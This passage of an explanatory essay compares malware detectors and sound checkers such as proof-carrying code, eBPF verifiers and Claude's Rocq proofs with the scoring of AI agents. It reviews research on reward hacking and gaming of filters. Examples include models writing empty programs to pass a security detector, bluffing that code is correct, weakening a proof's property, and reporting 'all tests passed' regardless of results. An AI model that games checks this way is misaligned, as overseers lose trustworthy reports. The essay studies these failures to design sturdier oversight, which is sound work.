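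| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every product first missed | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The drop from 0.997 to 0.572 somewhat overstates the difference, because precision falls when malicious files are scarce. The new families are a fairer comparison. They were even scarcer than the files that had escaped the antivirus products, and the classifier had never seen them, yet it did much better on them. The chance that the classifier ranks a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one doesn't depend on scarcity. It fell from 99.7% for ordinary malware to 95.4% for the initially missed files, so the classifier misranked pairs about fifteen times as often.

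This suggests that whatever hid these files from commercial products also hid them from a separately built classifier. It doesn't show that the files' writers meant to evade detection, since a file may be missed because it is unusual. The 6,315 files also can't show how often malware evades detection, because Joyce and colleagues took a fixed number of ordinary files each week but gathered initially missed ones from the whole period to make that set as large as possible.

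Ageing had little effect on the classifier over this shorter span. It scored 0.997 on ordinary malware that appeared up to 12 weeks after its training data ended. A detector can therefore keep a nearly perfect average over a few months while doing badly on the few files that most resemble harmless ones.

### Who decides what counts as malware

Studies that test classifiers need to know which files are malicious, but nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so researchers use the verdicts of antivirus products. Kan and colleagues count an app as malicious if at least four products on VirusTotal flag it. Joyce and colleagues require five products with no known relationship to one another, and Maffia and colleagues require ten. Both classifier studies count a file as harmless if no product flags it, and leave out the files in between.

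A malicious file that no product ever catches is labeled harmless in the data. If a new classifier flags it, the researchers record a false alarm. They also leave out doubtful files, which are presumably among the hardest to judge, so the test is easier than real use.

Antivirus products can also share a mistake. Packing, which compresses a program until it runs, makes code harder to inspect. Malware writers pack their programs to foil analysis, but legitimate companies also do it to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examines how classifiers that rely on static features handle packed files. Static machine-learning products on VirusTotal had a high false positive rate on these files, according to the project's description of its data, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. If enough products treat packing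 as a sign of malware, a harmless packed program can end up with a malicious label, and a classifier trained on such labels will learn to make the same mistake.

The trend studies have a related problem, because their samples contain only malware that somebody eventually caught. If antivirus products eventually catch all the ordinary programs but only some of the evasive ones, the samples will understate the share of malware that is evasive.

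| Evasive programs among the 1,000 | Share of those eventually caught | Evasive share of the collected sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 11% |
| 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 400 | 25% | 14% |

If the products improve until they catch every evasive program, measured evasion rises from 11% to 20% even though the malware hasn't changed. If evasive programs instead become twice as common and half as likely to be caught, measured evasion rises only to 14%. The increase that Maffia and colleagues found could therefore overstate or understate the real one, and their data can't show which.

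Malware researchers cannot draw a random sample of the programs that nobody has caught. An AI developer, however, has all of its own agents, including those that passed the filter, so it can run a held-out check on a random selection of them. Ideally, the agents should be unable to tell this check from ordinary use, since much malware already looks for signs of analysis.

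## What a static check can guarantee

Virus scanners and malware classifiers kept making mistakes even as they improved, and some of those mistakes were unavoidable. Fred Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it is a virus. A check can still give a guarantee about the programs it accepts if its designers let it reject some good ones. Web browsers and the Linux operating system have used such checks.

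### Why no detector is perfect

Cohen defined a virus as any program that can infect other programs by changing them to carry a copy of it, possibly an altered one. He proved that no perfect virus detector can exist by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction.

1. Suppose a program D can examine any program, always finishes, and always returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
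2. Somebody could then write a program C that contains D and begins by running D on C's own text. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program.
3. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing, so C is not a virus and D is wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong.

D gets C wrong either way, so there is no perfect D. Cohen argued that judging programs by their behaviour has the same problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, fits the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only when given certain inputs. A detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which the proof shows it can't do perfectly.

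Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result far beyond viruses. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

The usual proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "password". For any program H, one could write a new program that runs H with its output hidden and then prints "password". The new program prints the word exactly when H stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Therefore no such checker can exist.

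The theorem does not apply to properties of form. A simple program can decide without error whether a file contains a certain run of bytes, or whether every function has a comment above it. A legibility filter may likewise check form without error, but the theorem applies once someone uses its results to judge behaviour.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Neither proof gives an error rate. Both are consistent with a detector that is wrong about one program in a trillion, and with one that is wrong about half of them. Both proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a checker could in principle follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which the program would repeat itself forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this method is impractical.

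Cohen thought detection had some use, because someone who has a particular virus can write a check that finds it. But anyone who knows how that check works can write a virus that gets past it. Cohen also considered flagging any program that used certain services unusually often, but pointed out that an author who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed under it.

Experiments can measure how badly a detector does against such an author. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) studied detectors that analyse what a program's instructions would do, instead of matching patterns of bytes. These detectors were highly effective on the malware of the time, so Moser and colleagues examined how they would fare against adversaries who took them into account. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware.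 The study shows what a capable adversary could do to the detectors of 2007, but it provides little evidence of how often real malware got past them.

The proofs also allow a sound checker, which refuses any program it can't prove safe. Such a checker may refuse safe programs, but it never accepts an unsafe one. It refuses Cohen's program C, so C infects nothing, and the only loss is that a program that turned out to be harmless was refused.

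Some loss of this kind is inevitable, because Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, accepts only programs with the property and never refuses one that has it. Cohen thought that rules that err on the side of caution tend to make a system less and less usable for sharing, until its users are completely isolated from one another. But Cohen was discussing rules that track who has influenced each piece of information, under which an overcautious mark can spread to everything that information later affects. A checker that judges each program separately passes on no such marks, so its losses need not grow.

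### Programs that carry a proof

Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997, puts most of the work on the program's supplier. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the areas of memory a program may read or change. A tool on the recipient's computer goes through the program and produces a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier must prove that formula and send the proof with the program. The recipient's computer then checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones and that the last step is the formula.

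Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is fairly easy. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the proof will usually fail the check. If it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

An agent under pressure to pass may keep changing its program until the check accepts it. If the check is a virus scanner, the result may be the same virus with different bytes, whereas a correct proof checker accepts only programs that obey the policy. The proof checker also rejects good programs whose suppliers don't find a proof, perhaps because the reason the program is safe is too complicated or because nobody thought the effort worthwhile.

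### Native Client

Google's Native Client, a system from the late 2000s, let web pages run compiled machine code inside the Chrome browser. Its validator checked the code without running it and rejected any program that broke strict layout rules. The validator had to be able to find every instruction by reading from beginning to end, and no instruction could cross the boundary between one 32-byte block and the next. A jump to an address computed at run time had to go through a short, fixed sequence of instructions that forced it to land at the start of a block. The validator also rejected code containing instructions that would call the operating system directly.

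These rules stopped a program from jumping into the middle of an instruction, which would have let it run code the validator had never examined. Together with the processor's memory protection, they confined the program to its own region of memory and to the services Native Client offered it. Ordinary programs, however harmless, failed validation until their developers rebuilt them with Google's modified compiler. The original design did not support programs that wrote new machine code while running. Google later retired Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, another format that browsers check before running.

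The validator was a syntactic monitor, since it checked only the form of the code. Passing it still guaranteed something about behaviour, because a program in that form could not do what the rules were meant to prevent. The forms that most legibility filters reward provide no such guarantee. Clear variable names and orderly reasoning may be more common in honest work, but a harmful program can have them too.

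### The eBPF verifier

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the computer, so a faulty program running inside it can crash the whole machine. Linux lets administrators add small programs to its kernel through a system called eBPF, for tasks such as handling network traffic. A verifier checks each program before the kernel loads it. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier tries to ensure that the program accesses only the memory it is allowed to, treats data as the right type, releases the resources it takes, eventually stops, avoids errors such as dividing by zero, and doesn't overflow the kernel's small stack.

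The verifier follows every path through the program and records a range of possible values for each quantity. If the ranges leave room for a violation, it refuses the program. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that fails. The program has an 800-byte area of memory. It writes one record at the start, whose length u may be anything from 0 to 800 bytes. It then writes another directly after it, using at most the remaining 800 − u bytes. The second record can't go past the end, because

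u + (800 − u) = 800.

But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length as separate ranges. Each runs from 0 to 800, so their sum runs from 0 to 1,600. The verifier doesn't track that a later start means a shorter length, and it rejects the program because byte 1,600 would be out of bounds.

Refusals like this are routine. Jia and colleagues collected 72 code changes that developers had made to get eBPF programs past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe every time. The most common fix, in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's complexity limits. In 22 cases the developers got the compiler to produce code the verifier would accept, and in 15 they rearranged their own code to help the verifier keep track of values. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier. The developers of BMC, a program that speeds up a popular data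 store, had to write seven eBPF programs when two would otherwise have been enough, and had to limit the size of the data BMC could handle.

Like the virus writers, these developers changed a program's form to satisfy a filter and tried to keep its function. Here it was harmless, because any version that a correct verifier accepts has the properties that the verifier checks. The changes didn't always make the code more readable, though. In Cilium, a networking project, developers replaced an ordinary line of C with assembly language, which is closer to machine code, so that the compiler wouldn't turn it into something the verifier rejected. A programmer would probably find the new version harder to follow. Pressure to pass a sound checker can therefore make code safer in one respect and less legible to people.

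Proof-carrying code has returned as a way to reduce these refusals. In two systems that Cai and colleagues discuss, the verifier does its usual analysis and asks for a proof only where that analysis fails. If P describes the path through the program and C is the safety condition, it constructs the formula

P and not C,

which would be true if the program took that path and broke the condition. The kernel accepts the step if someone supplies a valid proof that the formula can never be true. For the program with the 800-byte area, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The crucial steps cancel u against −u, which the verifier's ranges could not do. According to Cai and colleagues, these systems have made it possible to accept thousands of safe programs that the kernel used to reject. So a sound checker can become less strict without giving up its guarantee, provided the added proof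 checking is correct.

### Rejecting the known bad and accepting the proved safe

A virus scanner accepts a program unless it detects something known to be bad, whereas a sound checker accepts a program only if it can establish that the program is safe. The two may agree about most familiar programs, but a new kind of virus can get past the scanner, while the checker rejects safe programs that it can't verify. CodeQL and similar analysers, which some developers now use to reward coding models, mostly work like the scanner, because they search for patterns associated with known kinds of flaw.

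This difference changes what a drop in alarms means. In the earlier example, 65 alarms among 1,000 agents were compatible with 20 harmful agents or with 100. Suppose instead that a correct, sound checker refuses 65 programs out of 1,000. At most 65 lack the property, because the 935 it accepted all have it. That bound holds whatever training or selection came before. Pressure to pass can change which programs people or agents submit, but it can't produce an accepted program that lacks the property.

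| | Filter that rejects known bad forms | Checker that accepts only proved programs |
|---|---|---|
| A program unlike any earlier one | Passes | Fails unless someone can prove it safe |
| Typical mistake | Lets a harmful program through | Turns a safe program away |
| Who bears the cost | The users of the program | The program's author |
| Meaning of 65 alarms in 1,000 | Depends on error rates, which pressure can change | At most 65 programs lack the property |

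It is also easier to notice that a checker has rejected a safe program than that a scanner has missed a harmful one. An author whose safe program fails to load knows at once and has a reason to complain, which is how Jia and colleagues could find so many cases in project records. A harmful program that a scanner missed may go unnoticed. A developer who uses a sound checker can therefore learn a good deal about its faults from people whose safe programs it rejects.

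A high alarm count is weak evidence that programs are unsafe. If the checker rejected 400 programs, all 400 might be safe. In that case, a developer who dropped every agent whose code failed would be discarding agents for writing unusual code, and the remaining agents would be no safer.

### When the checker itself is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the checker works as intended. Cai and colleagues tried to describe one of the new kernel proof checkers formally and found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of code. In places, the checker used incorrect rules of arithmetic or logic, accepted a step's conclusion without checking it, or mishandled memory. Some of these bugs could have let an unsafe program into the kernel with a false proof.

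Such a bug is a blind spot, and pressure to pass could lead to programs that exploit it, as happens with a scanner, even if nobody means to attack the checker. The people who build these systems do consider intent, though. Jia and colleagues explain that eBPF's safety rules exist to stop programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel, and that in practice eBPF no longer tries to support unprivileged users. Administrators install the programs, which are trusted not to be malicious. A verifier that works well enough for careful programmers who make occasional mistakes may be inadequate for a process that tries thousands of variations and keeps the ones that pass.

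Cai and colleagues built a replacement, Keel, and gave a computer-checked proof that it accepts a proof only if the formula can't be true. On 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted all those the older checker had accepted and 16 more valid ones. It also rejected the false proofs that had fooled the older checker. Overall, it was 1.3 times as fast as the older checker.

Keel itself depends on parts that nobody has proved correct, including the eBPF verifier, which constructs the formula, and the compiler that turns Keel into machine code. If the verifier constructs the wrong formula, Keel can correctly check a proof of something irrelevant. The proof of Keel reduces the amount of code that could contain a dangerous mistake and leaves the remaining assumptions where others can examine them.

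In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann is optimistic about using such checkers on the work of AI. He argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This argument relies on the checker being small and itself verified. The 13 bugs show how much depends on that condition, but they don't count against the argument, because the checker that contained them was neither especially small nor verified.

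### Proofs written by an AI model

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving things about ordinary software was the labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and reports that such proofs used to take years of expert effort.

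The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a property that had to hold for every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries' code. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

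Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a program for constructing formal proofs, and Rocq's kernel, its small proof-checking core, checked them against the required properties. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. No person could read either amount, but the proofs don't have to be legible to anyone because Rocq checks the logic of each step. Their length would be a serious problem for a filter that judged whether they looked convincing.

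According to EconoTimes, the guarantee covers the 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. It assumes a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude had to fix some bugs along the way, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. For the libraries it fixed, the proof presumably applies to the repaired code, so anyone still using an old version can't rely on it.

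Anthropic is also publishing the required properties for some targets that Claude could not prove. Those failures are hard to interpret because the code may have an undiscovered bug, or it may be safe but difficult to reason about. Counting only the successes would overstate how much existing software a sound checker could accept today, although the project's speed suggests that the share is growing quickly.

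### A proof covers only the property it states

A program can pass a sound checker and still do the wrong thing. *Heimdall* (2026), which presents a system for translating eBPF programs into Rust, describes nine classes of bug that the eBPF verifier doesn't catch. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine real bugs in programs that the verifier had accepted, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. It also fixed 137 places in 115 programs where the code called a kernel function without checking whether the call had worked.

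Some of the accepted programs in *Heimdall* broke memory safety because of faults in the verifier, but others broke no rule that the verifier was meant to enforce. For example, a program can ask the kernel to fill an area of memory, ignore the error when the request fails, and use whatever was there before. The verifier checks that the program is allowed to use that memory, but not that the contents are what the programmer wanted.

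The choice of property matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write for Runtime Verification, a company that does this kind of work. In *The proof is in the spec*, they discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalise some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of proposed fixes. They accept that the bugs were real and think the method is excellent for finding them, but they don't think such a run can establish whether the code is correct. They think the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

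If the same agent writes the program, the property and the proof, the checker can confirm only that the three fit together, not that the property is adequate. An agent rewarded for passing might choose a property so weak that almost any program has it. The proof would be valid, but a person who saw only the word "verified" could easily think it established more. Someone other than the agent therefore has to write the property, or at least read it carefully, which is much less work than reading the program.

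For many harms, people know how to write the property. They can require that a program never change a file outside a certain folder, or never open a network connection. If a correct checker accepts a program under such a rule, the program will follow the rule even if the agent that wrote the program was trying to do harm.

No comparable specification exists for "not deceptive". Whether a message deceives someone depends on what the agent had reason to believe and on what the reader will conclude, and neither is a value in the computer's memory that a formula could refer to. A simple substitute, such as a rule against false sentences, would forbid fiction and honest mistakes but allow an agent to mislead people with carefully chosen true sentences. Even Cohen's definition of a virus, which concerns only copying, included ordinary compilers and a useful program he proposed that would ask the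 user's permission and then compress files to save space.

The proofs are also about programs, including programs an agent might write, not the agent itself. Suppose an agent has to report how many tests its software passed. It could write a reporting program that provably never crashes, never touches forbidden memory and always stops, but prints "all tests passed" whatever the results were. A sound checker for those properties would be right to accept the program. If the agent earns reward when people believe the report, the checker gives the agent no reason to make the report true.

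## When scoring rewards real improvement and when it rewards gaming

Developers can't express most of what they want from an agent as a property that a sound checker could verify, so they score what the agent produces. An agent can raise its score by doing better work or by making poor work look better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can create an incentive to do better work. Their examples are students and restaurants, but the mathematics applies to anything that adjusts its effort to raise a score.

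### The effort model

An agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only certain features, such as a test mark. Each feature depends on the effort that goes into the actions affecting it:

feature i = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …).

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, and αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always rises with effort, though the gains may shrink. The evaluator combines the features with a monotone rule, so higher feature values never lower the score, and raising at least one of them always increases it. The agent knows the rule and divides its effort to maximize its score.

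Suppose the evaluator wants the agent to put its whole effort budget into one honest action. *Substitutability* is the least total effort, across any mix of actions, needed to match one unit of honest effort on every feature. It can't exceed 1, because a unit of honest effort matches itself. If it is below 1, the agent can replace its honest effort with a different mix of actions, keep every feature at least as high, and use the leftover effort to raise its score, so no monotone rule, however elaborate, will get the agent to put any effort into the honest action. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if substitutability is exactly 1, a linear rule, which is a weighted sum of the features, can make honest effort the agent's best choice. The size of the budget and the shape of the functions affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

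Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can study, copy answers on the test, or look up the homework online. Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 to both marks, while a unit of either kind of cheating adds 3 to one mark. Cheating is the quicker way to raise either mark alone. But matching a unit of studying on both takes

2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3

units of cheating. Studying needs only 1, so substitutability is 1 and the teacher can get the student to study. If the two marks count equally and returns don't diminish, a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade and a unit of cheating adds 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works. If the test counts for 80%, copying adds 2.4 and beats studying.

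Now suppose cheating adds 5 instead of 3. A student can then match a unit of studying with only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit of cheating, so no weighting of the two marks will make studying the better choice. Grading on the lower mark wouldn't help either, because a student who splits a unit of effort between the two kinds of cheating gets 2.5 on both marks, while one who studies gets 2.

So honest conduct can win even if it is the slower way to satisfy each measure, as long as it satisfies several at once. Using a legibility filter alone removes this advantage, because honest work then has to be at least as efficient as every trick, and rewording an explanation usually takes less effort than fixing the code it describes. Adding a test suite could help, since real repairs may improve both the test results and the explanation, but the weights still matter. With the classroom's first set of numbers,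 if a developer responded to an incident by giving the filter 80% of the score, reassuring explanations would become more rewarding than repairs, even though the filter had not changed.

### Adding more measures

If a unit of honest work adds h to each of n measures and a unit of any trick adds c to only one, it takes n × h/c units of tricks to match a unit of honest work. In the harder classroom, where studying adds 2 and cheating adds 5, adding a third measure such as an oral exam raises the cheating needed to match a unit of studying from 4/5 of a unit to 6/5, so the teacher can induce studying again. This assumes that cheating on the oral exam takes separate effort. If a single trick added 2.5 to every measure, at most 0.8 units of cheating would match a unit of studying, however many measures there were.

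Several evaluators that share a weakness may be no better than one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models judged a model's answers to school mathematics problems, and the reward was their average score. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The four judges were presumably similar enough that wrong answers could score well with all of them. A different kind of measure, such as a lie detector, might be harder to fool in the same way, and experiments that train language models with one are a possible test of this.

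A developer may be unable to get an agent to do two kinds of honest work at once. Suppose each unit of effort spent fixing bugs or writing accurate documentation adds 3 to that task's own measure, while a unit spent on a cosmetic rewrite adds 2 to both measures. Splitting one unit evenly between the honest tasks adds 1.5 to each measure, but three quarters of a unit of rewriting does the same. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem, no monotone scoring rule will then get the agent to do both honest tasks. Scoring only one measure would get the agent to do that task, but it would neglect the other.

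An honest action that no measure registers has a substitutability of 0, because doing nothing produces the same measurements. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study this case with a related economic model, in which an agent divides its effort among several qualities and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out, and they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

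The proof shows that some loss remains, but the loss may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. Suppose also that the agent's behaviour reflects the evaluation and the developer's real aims in equal parts. The agent then gives 80% of its effort to the measured quality and 20% to the other, when an even split would be best. Total quality falls by only about 5%, but the unmeasured quality falls by 37%, so the total would understate the damage if that quality were safety.

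Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can be combined badly in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of those pairs needs separate evaluation, and developers' spending on evaluation doesn't keep up, the share of those evaluations that gets done shrinks towards zero. Their argument seems plausible for narrow checks of each tool, but checking a task's final result could cover many combinations at once.

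### When the evaluation repeats

The effort model has a single round, so it ignores the advantage that real improvement lasts. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) reworks the classroom example with numbers that make cheating always the better choice in one round. A unit of studying adds 1 to both marks and a unit of cheating adds 3 to one, so 2/3 of a unit of cheating, split between the two marks, matches a unit of studying. The paper then lets knowledge carry over, so studying also raises every later mark.

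Over three equally weighted rounds, a unit of studying in the first round adds 1 to the grade in each round, for a total of 3. A unit in the second round adds 2 in total, and one in the third adds only 1. Cheating adds 1.5 in any round. The student therefore does best to study in the first two rounds and cheat in the last. No choice of weights can prevent the final cheating, because no later rounds remain in which the knowledge could help. A student who didn't know which round was the last would have more reason to keep studying.

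Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, put a price on this advantage. In their model, an agent faces a series of tests, moves up a level when it passes and down when it fails, and earns more at higher levels. A unit of improvement costs c⁺ and a unit of gaming costs less, c⁻. The agent keeps a fraction γ of its skill from one round to the next and values a reward in the next round at β times a reward now. A unit of improvement today therefore saves the agent from buying γ units next time, which is worth βγc⁺ now. The effective cost of improvement is

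(1 − βγ) × c⁺.

If the effective cost of improvement exceeds the cost of gaming, c⁻, the agent never improves, whatever tests the designer sets. When β and γ are both 0.8, improvement that costs 1.5 has an effective cost of 0.54. In simulations where gaming cost 1.2, well-chosen tests and rewards got the agent to improve steadily to the top level. When gaming cost 0.4, the agent made no effort to improve.

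The advantage depends on the agent caring about later rounds. When β is 0, the effective cost returns to the full c⁺. A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), shows that an agent that maximises each round's payoff separately only ever games, even though never gaming can earn more in the long run if the tests get harder in suitable steps. Reinforcement learning often scores each answer separately, so a model may get no direct credit for a skill that will help on later problems. But the skill stays in the model's parameters and can make later honest attempts more successful.

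A designer can also misjudge how long improvement lasts. In the simulations for *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, a designer who overestimated skill retention by 10% set tests that were too ambitious. Every agent gamed them, and the designer lost 82% of the value it would have gained with the right figure. Underestimating retention by 30% reduced that value by only 0.2%. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities for AI agents, so it would be safer to assume that improvement takes a lot of effort and wears off quickly.

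### Agents close to the pass mark

Many filters only accept or reject, and an agent that just misses the pass mark may need only a little luck to pass. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models agents that can either manipulate their score or improve. Each option reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount, which is larger for improvement. Both have uncertain effects on the score, but improvement tends to raise it more. Suppose passing adds 1 to an agent's utility. Manipulation reduces utility by 0.1 and raises the score by 0 to 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Improvement reduces utility by 0.4 and raises the score by 10 to 20 points.

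| Points short of the pass mark | Expected gain from manipulation | Expected gain from improvement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Manipulate |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Improve |
| 12 | −0.1 | 0.4 | Improve |
| 18 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Do nothing |

An agent one point below the pass mark would certainly pass if it improved, but manipulation works nine times in ten and takes a quarter of the effort. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that agents just below the pass mark manipulate in all three response patterns their model allows. When improvement takes too much effort, no agents improve.

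They also find that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher pass mark. Under their assumptions, fewer unqualified agents then get through by manipulation, and more agents improve if improving is easy enough. But some qualified agents now have to manipulate to be accepted. A stricter legibility filter could likewise teach a harmless agent to manipulate how its work appears.

The repeated model can give the opposite result. For tests of intermediate difficulty, Huang and colleagues find that agents close to the threshold improve and those further away cheat. In their model, both actions take more effort the further an agent is from the threshold, so an agent close to it can improve with little effort and keep most of the benefit. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the effort is the same at any distance, and agents make only one decision. Whether agents that narrowly miss the threshold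 are the ones to worry about therefore depends on how the effort needed to improve grows with distance and how long the improvement lasts, which a developer would have to measure.

### Rational agents and trained models

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume an agent that knows the scoring rule and optimises perfectly, and an evaluator that knows how effort turns into features. They also analyse only a single agent, or a group whose members all have the same abilities and costs. Wang and Huang require only that a model behave as if it were maximising some suitable objective, and they suggest testing this by checking whether its choices are consistent as its resources change.

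Some evidence suggests that language models plan roughly as the theory expects. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, on where to put their effort. The models were not given the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response did, although it spread effort more evenly and varied more from person to person. This makes the rational agent a reasonable approximation for a model that deliberately plans how to pass a filter, but training can also produce gaming without any such plan.

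Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well rewards predict the outcome of training. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, because no test can confirm that a program is correct. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability p. On a buggy program, honesty earns more on average if pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on this task, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsing, so comparing the rewards was a good guide in those cases.

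When the ratio was just below 1, it wasn't enough to predict the outcome. In one set of runs on the logic puzzles, the ratio was 0.95, so bluffing was rewarded slightly more at the start. Four runs used a real checker, and four others rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty fell in all eight runs, but it recovered to between 68% and 85% with the real checker and collapsed every time with random rewards. The checker rewarded only honest attempts that worked, so the model got better at them, and they began to receive more reward than bluffs before the model stopped trying them. The effort model can't explain this recovery because it treats the return on each action as fixed.

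Increasing the reward for honesty did not always help. At a ratio of 3, two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because their tendency to answer "buggy" had spread to programs without bugs. The effort model treats each action separately, but training a neural network on one problem also changes its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that whether training drifted towards or away from reward hacking depended on the size of the training steps, and that the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

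The effort model also assumes that the agent knows every available action, but training can reinforce only the actions an agent tries. Neither an easy trick nor an honest method can be rewarded until the agent tries it. *SimHack* (2026) simulates training runs to predict when reward hacking will take over. It builds on earlier evidence that how often an agent hacks before training helps predict this.

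The order of training can matter as much as the final reward. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on the logic puzzles by rewarding only answers the checker could confirm, then switched to a reward whose ratio slightly favoured bluffing at the model's original success rate. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When the same model trained under the second reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was no higher than 47% at the end.

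## Coding models trained against static analysers

Coding models trained against static analysers are the closest AI parallel to viruses that face static detectors. An analyser such as CodeQL looks for known kinds of flaw. Unlike a sound checker, it does not prove that a program is free of them when it finds none.

Developers can use a static analyser's findings in two ways. In a repair loop, the model writes a program, the analyser lists problems, and the model revises the program until the list is empty or it reaches the limit on rounds. Each round pushes the program towards a form the analyser accepts, but the model's parameters stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the findings become part of the reward, so training changes the parameters to favour programs the analyser accepts.

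Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe such a reward. Their method, REAL, uses a detector they built for 18 kinds of security weakness. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an ordinary input. The detector traces each input through the code and raises an alert if it can reach the database without a step that makes it safe. A program scores 1 for security if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

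α × security score + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed,

where α sets the balance. Code that fails to run gets −1.

In an early experiment that rewarded only the detector's verdict, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. In a later comparison using a model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding the verdict alone raised the share of programs that passed the detector from 34% to 90%, but the share that passed and also worked rose only from 11% to 12%. With both parts of the reward, the share that passed and worked reached 60%.

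The same detector provided the training reward and the security scores, so the 60% partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy the detector. Yao and colleagues also trained models using safety tests that run the code instead of the detector's verdict, and these models scored worse. But the detector also produced those scores, which favoured the models trained on it.

An analyser can also fail to exert any pressure. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) added a penalty for findings from Bandit, a Python analyser. Bandit found nothing in any of the 20 programs they evaluated per model, so the security score could not distinguish between models.

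### Four kinds of feedback in a repair loop

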